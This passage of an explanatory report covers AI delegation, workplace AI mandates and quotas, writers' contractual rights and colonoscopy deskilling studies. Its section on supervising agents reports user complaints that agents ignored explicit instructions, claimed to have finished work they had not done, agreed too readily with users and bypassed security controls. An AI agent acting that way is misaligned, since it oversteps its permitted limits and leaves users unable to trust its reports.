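People were most willing to delegate travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37). They were least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of ratings were for no AI. Opinion was split on personal finance, which had the second-highest share of answers for "none" (19%) and the third-highest for "the entire amount" (17%). Across all areas, 16% of ratings were for no AI and 15% were for complete delegation, so most fell in between.

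People who trusted the agent more wanted to delegate more. Those who feared that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less, but this association was much weaker. Concern about privacy was not measurably associated with wanting to delegate once the researchers accounted for the other factors. These associations don't establish cause, and people may come to trust agents because they already like delegating.

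Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people often want AI to do much of the work while they stay involved or have the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask for approval before confirming. However, only 9% of the 2,156 usable written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did, while 66% described AI as a helper, which may imply a wish for control. The researchers put this question only to people who wanted at least some AI involvement.

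The sample probably overstates enthusiasm for agents. Everyone in it had used AI before, 62% had a positive view of it, and 54% used language models at least daily. They were also asked to assume that the AI could do the whole job. The broader June survey of US adults found much less enthusiasm. Even these experienced users wanted no AI in about one rating in six, which suggests that the wish to do some things oneself does not come only from unfamiliarity with the technology.

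### What delegation costs in supervision

A user who hands a task to an agent still has to check the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, the researchers found 4,367 posts in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They sorted the failures into 23 types. In the most common type, 15% of reported failures, the agent kept running without making progress. In 13% it ignored an explicit instruction, and in 10% it claimed to have done something it had not done.

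These percentages show what people complain about, not how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues showed failure scenarios to 73 people who often use agents, and 14 to 17 people rated each of five types of failure. Fifteen of 17 had experienced an agent agreeing too readily with the user, five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen one expose private information.

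Participants tended to expect more serious types of failure to be harder to notice. The correlation between their ratings of seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two ratings ranked the failures in exactly opposite order. The ratings show only what participants believed, since nobody tested whether they would have caught the failures. If participants are right, experience is a poor guide to how much checking an agent needs, because users mostly learn from the mistakes they notice.

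One participant described throwing away an agent's changes, redoing the repair by hand and afterwards checking every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. A Reddit user complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work. These accounts do not show how long supervision usually takes, but a simple formula shows when it is worth it. Suppose a task takes t minutes by hand, instructing and checking the agent takes s minutes, and the user has to redo the task with probability p. Delegation then takes s + pt minutes on average, so it saves time only if

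p < 1 − s/t.

If instructing an agent and checking its work takes seven minutes, delegating a 20-minute task saves time on average as long as the user has to redo it less than 65% of the time. For an eight-minute task, the limit is 12.5%. Users can save more time by checking less, but they will miss more failures. The same happens if they stop reading requests, as people may do after approving many in a row. Users also need to know how to do the task themselves if they have to redo it.

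Most of this evidence comes from programming. The Reddit communities were largely about coding, and 45% of the participants worked in software engineering. Programmers can compare files before and after an agent changes them, but a traveller has no record of the cheaper flight an agent overlooked. Checking a booking properly may mean repeating the search, which takes about as long as booking without the agent. A traveller who decides an agent isn't worth the trouble can usually stop using it, but an employee whose manager requires AI may not have that choice.

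## Workplaces that require staff to use AI

An employer can take away the option of working without AI by ordering staff to use it, grading them on how they use it, setting output targets that only AI users can reach, or withdrawing the older tools. Output targets are the hardest to get around, because faking twice as much finished work is much harder than meeting a usage quota with pointless queries.

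Software developers use AI the most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day in 2026, while Pew found in February that 24% of all US adults used chatbots daily. Figures on how many workplaces require AI use are harder to find. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens (the units of text in which AI companies measure use) or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms, but "some" could mean dozens of employers or thousands. The same report cites a survey by Gallup and the non-profit Jobs for the Future, in which more than half of employees said they had less say than they wanted over new technology at work.

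### Orders and performance reviews

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop software company Shopify, told staff that using AI well was "a fundamental expectation" of everyone. Teams that wanted to hire first had to show that AI could not do the work. Lütke wrote that people were welcome to try opting out of learning to use AI, but he could not see it working.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not sign up for AI coding tools. Brian Armstrong, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that he had given engineers until the end of the week to sign up, though he did not yet require them to use the tools every day. He then called those who had not signed up to a Saturday meeting. Those with a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, kept their jobs.

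Meta relied on performance reviews. In 2025 its head of personnel said the company would expect "AI-driven impact" from its staff the following year, according to Fortune (2026). Employees who used AI heavily tended to get labels such as "AI Native", WIRED reported. Early in 2026 Meta also began requiring engineers to use AI tools and added token use to the hundreds of measures in its performance system, according to 龙's article on a Chinese financial news site, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their token counts, a habit known as tokenmaxxing.

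On 1 September 2026 two Meta executives told engineers that the company would stop using token counts to judge their impact. Under new review guidelines, results "can be supported by AI or other means". Meta called this a clarification. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Meta had always judged people on their contributions and had never used the "AI Native" label in reviews. But *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (eWeek, 2026) reported in February that Meta was grading employees on how well they used AI.

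Officially, a Meta engineer may write code by hand again. But according to the September memo, agents now assist with 93% of the company's code changes, and managers should consider the quality, speed and difficulty of people's work. An engineer who works by hand will be competing on speed with colleagues who nearly all use agents, and so may still be penalized for working without AI even though using it is no longer required.

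Other employers have chosen measures that are harder to inflate. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, grades employees on AI but gives them no credit for the time it saves. *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI* (Royle, 2026) reports that at Remote, which handles payroll and hiring for other companies, anyone who skips a compulsory five-hour AI course falls short of expectations in their performance review. This requirement is mild, because employees can finish the course and go on working without AI. Cost is another reason to stop rewarding employees for using more AI. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported in July that employers were changing their incentives as the bills came in.

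There is little evidence so far that employers are withdrawing non-AI tools. The company that He and colleagues studied retired Cursor in February 2026, but Cursor is an AI coding tool, and most developers had already moved to another one, Claude Code. Code editors cost almost nothing to keep, so employers have little reason to take them away. Older ways of working that need other people's time, such as having a colleague read one's code, are more likely to disappear.

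### What a quota produces

The best evidence on quotas comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studies a large Chinese medical-device company under the pseudonym MedTech Corp. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search company documents and customer records. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to make at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the quota got a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

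Another 31.2% of staff used the assistant for the first time in April and 9.1% in May. Despite the threat of fines, nearly half had not tried it after two months. Those who used it mostly aimed to meet the quota. Of the employees who made any queries, 12% made exactly 200 and 95% made no more than 220, and queries surged at the end of each month. Almost a third of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

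In July the company halved the quota, but its branches told staff at different times, and 15 of them were still enforcing the old quota in December. This let Gong and colleagues compare branches under the old and new quotas. The lower quota cut use by 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The number of useful queries barely changed. Sales staff, the only group with individual results, sold 7% more.

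The sales figure is surprisingly large. Even at two minutes each, 29 queries take about an hour a month, so the time saved can hardly explain the figure. Gong and colleagues also compared a high quota with a lower one rather than with no quota, and they credit the original order with getting many people to try the assistant.

A quota like this is a nuisance for people who would rather work without AI, but it does little to stop them. At 20 seconds each, 200 pointless queries a month take a little over an hour, and nobody has to use the answers. Arvind Karunakaran, a Stanford researcher, told the Washington Post that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later feel devalued and find ways to meet the requirement in form only.

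### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff in June 2025 with a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which others normally review before it is merged into the product. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

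The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Comparing AI users with non-users directly would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive. The before-and-after analysis used the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 adopted AI and 113 had no recorded use.

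| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Days per month on which a developer was active | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

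The company reached its target after ten months, but the email had little direct effect on output. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. In the researchers' main estimate, the gain had reached about 46% by April 2026. The rest of the doubling reached everyone at once, including non-users, and it is unclear from the data how much of it came from AI. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result is conclusive. AI use fairly clearly raised output, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

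Developers do not seem to have cheated by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the pull requests got bigger. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse fell slightly. That rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but reversals are a crude measure because they miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

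Code review suffered because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, which doubled each reviewer's load. Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment, and the company sent more of the work to AI reviewers. The target didn't reflect any of this because it counted every merged change equally, whether someone had read it carefully or not at all.

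### Coding by hand under the target

Before the target, an average developer at this company produced about 21 pull requests a month, over 14 active days. Doubling that output at the same pace would take 28 active days a month, which is more than the number of working days. Someone who codes by hand would have to work twice as fast or make much smaller changes.

The target was an average, so a team could meet it without every developer doubling their output. If five people in a team of ten triple their output and the other five keep working without AI at their usual pace, the team's output doubles. But this protects the other five only while nobody compares individuals, because in a performance review they would look a third as productive as their colleagues.

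Using a little AI might not help much either. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Part of the difference may be because productive developers find more uses for AI. But the results suggest that developers who write the interesting code themselves and use AI only for tests would still fall well behind heavy users.

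The pressure to use AI is weaker on older code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A developer who knows a fourteen-year-old system well may be able to keep working by hand without looking slow.

Few developers tried to work without AI. Of the 113 with no recorded AI use, 36 had submitted at least one change that the company labelled as AI-written, so the true number was probably nearer 77. After the release of a new model in February 2026, only 36 developers in the study were working without AI. Even they could not avoid it altogether, because by the end of the study about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, and anyone reviewing colleagues' work was mostly reading code that AI had helped to write. AI tools also reviewed most changes, whoever had written them, so developers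 at this company could still choose to write code by hand but were losing the chance to have another person read it properly.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Many developers don't want to give up AI, even when someone pays them to. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, encountered this reluctance when it tried to repeat an experiment. In early 2025 it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August it began a larger study with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

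More developers than before refused to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 also played some part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

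These developers were volunteers working on projects they chose, and no employer required them to use AI. Their preference weakens any suggestion that developers use AI only because managers make them. It doesn't show how many developers would rather work by hand, because METR did not set out to count them. It also doesn't show that those who refused could no longer work without AI.

The refusals probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and doesn't speed up the others, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the total for the seven tasks left in the study falls from 70 hours to 54, a saving of 23%. The absence of the keenest AI users has the same effect.

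In METR's raw results, AI saved the returning developers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%, but both estimates are uncertain enough that it may have slowed them down. METR considers these results a poor guide to the real effect and believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. As fewer people agree to work without AI, researchers will find it harder to measure what it adds, and employers will have less evidence for deciding whether to require it.

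### The screenwriters' contract

Unlike most employees, film and television writers in the United States have a written right to refuse to use AI for writing. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won it in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. The clause, reproduced in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), bars a company from requiring a writer, "as a condition of employment", to use a generative AI program that produces what would count as literary material if a writer had written it. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent.

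According to the WGA's summary, the guild kept the clause in its new agreement, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. The main addition on AI concerns scripts that studios license to train AI systems. On its *Know Your Rights* page, updated in November 2026, the guild tells members that a company cannot make them use software such as ChatGPT when writing.

The clause covers only programs that write, so a studio could still require a plagiarism checker. A studio may also give a writer an AI-written draft and tell them to work from it, as the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* explains. The studio has to disclose where the draft came from and cannot use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. These rules make such drafts less attractive to studios, but a writer can still spend weeks repairing one.

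Penalties for refusing to use AI are harder to prevent. Many writers work from one project to the next, and a producer who prefers writers willing to use AI can hire someone else next time. The writer would struggle to prove why they weren't hired again.

Other unions have more often won notice and consultation than a right to refuse. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that the news outlet Politico had broken its union contract by introducing AI tools without the required notice. The ruling protected the staff's say over the tools but did not give individual journalists the right to work without them.

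### Where the law gives no protection

US federal law contains no general right to refuse to use AI at work. In every state except Montana, employers can normally dismiss people for any reason that the law does not specifically forbid, and preferring to write one's own code is not a protected reason. Several laws help in particular cases:

- Employees who act together over their working conditions have protection from retaliation, even without a union. One engineer acting alone usually does not.
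- An employer generally has to bargain with a recognised union before changing working conditions, which may include introducing an AI mandate.
- An employee whose disability makes an AI tool hard to use can ask for a reasonable adjustment.
- An employee with a sincere religious objection can ask for an exemption, and since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling the employer has had to show a substantial burden in order to refuse.

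Noella Williams, the social media coordinator who objected to AI because of its environmental impact, would probably get no help from any of these. She might do better in the UK, where a tribunal accepted in 2009 that a belief about climate change can have the same legal protection as a religion, though her employer could still try to justify the requirement. UK employees with enough service can also challenge an unfair dismissal. But refusing a reasonable instruction is a recognised ground for dismissal, and many tribunals would probably find an instruction to use ordinary office software reasonable.

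Cornelißen points out that counting employees' tokens is legally delicate in Germany. A works council elected by employees has to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff, and this includes a token counter. But the council's power depends on the monitoring. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from allowing ChatGPT, partly because staff used their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did. An employer that raises everyone's targets and never looks at their AI use may therefore have less to negotiate.

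About two dozen employees sued Meta in July 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026). They say the company's May layoffs penalised people on medical or parental leave, who had no way to build up AI use. Meta denies this. If the employees win, companies will have to be more careful about how they count AI use, but the ruling would protect people who were unable to use AI rather than people who chose not to.

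### The employer's case

Employers routinely decide how people work. A firm can require staff to use a particular accounting program, and they have no right to keep the ledger on paper instead. If AI lets developers produce 50% more, an employer that pays the same salary for code written without it is paying for the employee's preference. Customers and colleagues may bear part of the cost.

Using the same tools also makes work more consistent. Staff can share instructions, cover for one another and learn from the same mistakes, and the company has only one set of tools to check for security. And it may seem unfair if some people meet a demanding target while others on the same pay do less because they enjoy working without AI.

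The productivity argument is strong, but it supports judging results more than dictating methods. When MedTech Corp counted AI use, it got thousands of worthless queries and a false picture of how much staff relied on the assistant. Asking staff is not much better, since Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them. Meta's new wording, which allows "AI or other means", lets people who code quickly by hand show that they can get results without AI, and lets slower ones accept a smaller bonus. This works only if a competent person can meet the standard for keeping their job without using AI.

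An employer can often get consistency by setting standards for the product, such as requiring every change to pass the same tests, whoever or whatever wrote it. The case for this approach is weaker where a whole team works through shared agents, because one person working outside the system can slow everyone down.

Measuring performance fairly can also count against AI users. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the people who produced more changes got the credit, while reviewers had twice as many to read. A fair measure would count the reviewing time against whoever produced the changes. Employees who are marked down for avoiding AI may also lose their manager's trust if they use it. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality.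 They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had.

Employers also have their own reason to let some staff work by hand, because someone has to be able to tell when the AI is wrong. Reviewers who approve changes without comment may get little practice at that. Whether and how quickly experienced people lose their skill this way is easier to measure in medicine, where researchers have compared doctors' results before and after AI was introduced.

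## Colonoscopy before and after AI was introduced

A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Over the next three months, the doctors found such growths in 22 of every 100 patients they examined without AI, down from 28 before. If AI caused the fall, patients could still choose an examination without AI, but it would be worse than before. Studies in Japan and Norway have found no such decline.

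### What the AI marks and what doctors count

An endoscopist, a doctor trained to use the camera, guides the tube to the far end of the bowel, then slowly pulls it back while studying the lining on a screen. The doctor looks for polyps, which are small growths, and especially for adenomas, a kind of polyp that can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas during the examination prevents some cancers.

The AI analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides whether the box contains a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it doesn't help with a polyp hidden behind a fold. The software takes over part of the searching, which is the skill at issue here, although it is not an AI agent.

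The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. *Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death* (Corley et al., 2014) compared US doctors and found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the examination.

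### Three months at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The clinics were in a trial in which the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI was introduced, to give doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

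| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per 100 patients | 54 | 43 |
| Advanced adenomas per 100 patients | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Patients with cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about six of every 100 patients, doctors missed every adenoma when they would have found at least one before AI was introduced. The 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 patients per 100.

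Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for differences in the patients' age, sex and symptoms, and estimated an odds ratio of 0.69. The odds of finding an adenoma were about 0.40 before AI (28.4 divided by 71.6). Multiplying these odds by 0.69 gives about 0.27, which corresponds to a detection rate of 21.5%. The adjusted fall is closer to seven patients per 100.

The fall was surprisingly quick. The data include 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 per doctor, and some of those the researchers excluded also used AI. It is hard to believe that so few examinations could erode skills built over 28 years. Romańczyk, who led the study, told Fortune (2025) that the results were a surprise and suggested over-reliance as a partial explanation. Doctors who are used to a prompt may search less attentively without one. This would be a lapse of attention rather than deskilling in the strict sense, and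 doctors might recover from it quickly, but they would still miss adenomas in the meantime.

### Objections to the Polish study

The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist, argues in a review of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), that other differences probably remain after the adjustment. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients.

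The results with AI switched on strengthen this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would have fallen even if doctors performed as well as before, and the gap between 22.4% and 25.3% would be the ordinary benefit of AI. The figures fit this explanation as well as the one Budzyń and colleagues prefer, that doctors became worse at finding adenomas without AI, which made AI look more useful than it was.

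The study also lacks data on withdrawal time, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors who draw the tube back more slowly have more time to find polyps, so faster withdrawals could explain part of the fall in detection. Doctors might have hurried because of a busier schedule, which would have nothing to do with AI. But AI might still be responsible if they hurried because they had come to expect a box around anything important, which is the effect that worries the researchers.

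The study also covered only 19 doctors, some of whom did fewer than ten colonoscopies in one of the periods. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall, and nobody has a good explanation for this. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the large falls at the two clinics with the highest starting rates could be due to regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results in one period to be followed by more ordinary ones in the next.

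Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, repeat another objection, that a real loss of skill should have shown up in the secondary outcomes. The objection is only partly convincing. The number of adenomas found per 100 patients fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, but the count varies so much between patients that the fall was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, did not fall at all. That is reassuring, but there were so few that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

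Several doctors wrote to the journal about the study. Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed out that it did not count sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions, since finding them takes more mental effort. They said their study offered hypotheses rather than firm conclusions, and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

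### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. There were 53 doctors, according to the team's *Author commentary* (2026). The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

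Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced continued to improve, even in rooms without it. The others improved with AI and stayed about the same without it.

This is good evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it doesn't contradict the Polish result as directly as it seems to. Doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss, and the Japanese study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The Polish study was short enough to avoid most of this problem, but a sudden change in patients could have affected its result more. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, welcomed the Japanese findings but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system.

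Doctors may find more adenomas with AI without finding more of the important ones. Henry and East (2026) noted in a letter that doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas and cancers without AI. There were 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. Henry and East suggest that the boxes may distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers say the numbers are small and the difference more likely comes from differences between the patients. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, and a doctor is unlikely to overlook something that size because a box has appeared elsewhere. The reply is persuasive, although the matching was supposed to make the patients alike.

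### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication from 2026. Mori also worked on the Polish study. In the Norwegian trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

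| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences in patients, neither the less experienced nor the experienced doctors were measurably better or worse after AI than before it. Three of the experienced doctors found more polyps than at the start, and three found fewer.

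Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A lapse that occurs while a doctor alternates between working with and without AI might fade once the doctor stops using it. If so, the lapse would most affect patients who decline AI at a hospital that normally uses it.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval extends to a fall of about five patients per 100. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. AI helps most with the smallest polyps, and relying on it might do the most harm there too.

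There is less evidence from other parts of medicine. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. In radiology, Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI, but this shows a change in behaviour during the experiment rather than a lasting loss of skill. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), which pools studies of lung scans, argues that radiologists preserve their skill if they read a scan before seeing the AI's marks. This seems sensible, but the pooled studies measured accuracy and reading time, not skill over the years. Reading first also added more than a minute per scan on average, although that increase could be due to chance.

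Trainees could be the worst affected, because they may never learn to work without AI ("never-skilling"), but early results don't show this. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. But the study included only six endoscopists, and those taught with AI may have differed from the others in other ways. Randomised experiments outside medicine give stronger evidence on learning.

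### What AI adds when it is on

Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. That gain of eight patients per 100 is larger than the drop of six per 100 in Poland. Many of the additional adenomas were tiny, and the gain for advanced growths was about one patient per 100.

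Results vary widely between hospitals. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025), the adenoma detection rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. At Zhou's hospital it was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using the system. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* (2026) reports no significant benefit when experts examined patients with an inherited high risk of bowel cancer.

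Nobody yet knows whether using AI in colonoscopy prevents cancer deaths. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it in its 2025 guideline because the evidence on cancer was too uncertain. AI leads doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026).

Whether AI increases the total number of detections depends partly on how often doctors use it. Suppose doctors find adenomas in a share c of patients before AI arrives. Afterwards they find them in a share a with AI on and b with it off. If AI is on for a share q of examinations, the average rate is qa + (1 − q)b, which is higher than before only if

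q > (c − b)/(a − b).

In the pooled trials, the detection rate was 36.7% without AI (c) and 44.7% with it (a). If the Polish result is genuine and applies elsewhere, the rate without AI might fall by six points, to 30.7%, after AI is introduced. AI would then have to be used in more than 43% of examinations to increase detections overall.

Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that the doctors in those trials had already become worse without AI. If so, 36.7% is the lowered rate and the original was 42.7%. AI would then have to be on for more than 75% of examinations to exceed the original rate, and using it every time would add only two patients per 100 instead of eight. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. The check would be worth making because the answer changes the benefit of AI fourfold.

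### The patient who says no

On these assumptions, a hospital that uses AI for 90% of its patients finds more adenomas overall, but the 10% examined without AI do worse than they would have before it was introduced. They have six fewer detections per 100 because their doctors use AI with other patients. This decline is harder to notice than a company closing its telephone line, because the hospital can still offer a colonoscopy without AI at the same price, with the same doctor and the same waiting time. That colonoscopy then fails the tests of quality and skill but passes the others.

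Doctors at a hospital that doesn't use AI at all get all their practice without it. Patients who want a doctor used to working alone may therefore do better to choose such a hospital than to ask for the AI to be turned off for their colonoscopy. If most hospitals adopt AI, patients will have fewer such hospitals to choose from, and those that remain will increasingly hire doctors who trained at hospitals that use it.

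Some doctors doubt that losing the older skill matters. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive who once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says they no longer need to, because the technology can deal with many of the complications. AI might make the older colonoscopy skill unnecessary too, but current systems depend on the doctor to expose the lining and judge each box the AI draws, so a less attentive doctor could make the examination worse even with AI.

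Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill rather than simply losing it, because a doctor who puts less effort into scanning each image can put more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or misleading. This view is reasonable for the average patient, but it offers little to someone who has declined AI and needs the doctor to scan each image.

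*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. However, Mori says in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that there is no established solution yet. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. A combined measure could rise every year while performance without AI fell. If a hospital published both records, patients could see what they would give up by declining AI.

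## Experiments that take the AI away

The Polish study could not show whether AI or a change in patients caused doctors to find fewer adenomas. Researchers can separate such causes by deciding at random who works with AI, then testing everyone without it. In several of these experiments, people who had used AI did worse unaided than people who had practised alone, especially if they had asked it for answers. But most of the experiments were short and tested people on unfamiliar tasks, so they are better evidence about learning than about experts losing skills.

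### What random assignment can show

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the AI with the effects of anything else that changed in between, such as the workload or the season. Random assignment avoids this because both groups work over the same period and, on average, start out equally able and motivated. If one group then does worse by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the AI.

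The control group usually practises too, so AI users can score below it without having lost any skill. Suppose two groups can each solve 50% of a set of problems. One practises alone and reaches 70%, while the other practises with AI and then reaches 60% without it. Both groups have improved, and Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns against treating such a gap as a loss of skill. A gap between one person's scores with and without AI doesn't show a loss either, because someone who solves 90% with AI and 60% without may never have managed more than 60% alone.

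People who do poorly after using AI may be trying less hard for a while, may have failed to learn something new (never-skilling), or may have lost an ability they once had (deskilling). These are hard to tell apart with a test given minutes after the AI is taken away, because someone who leaves a question blank may be unable to answer it or may just not feel like trying.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

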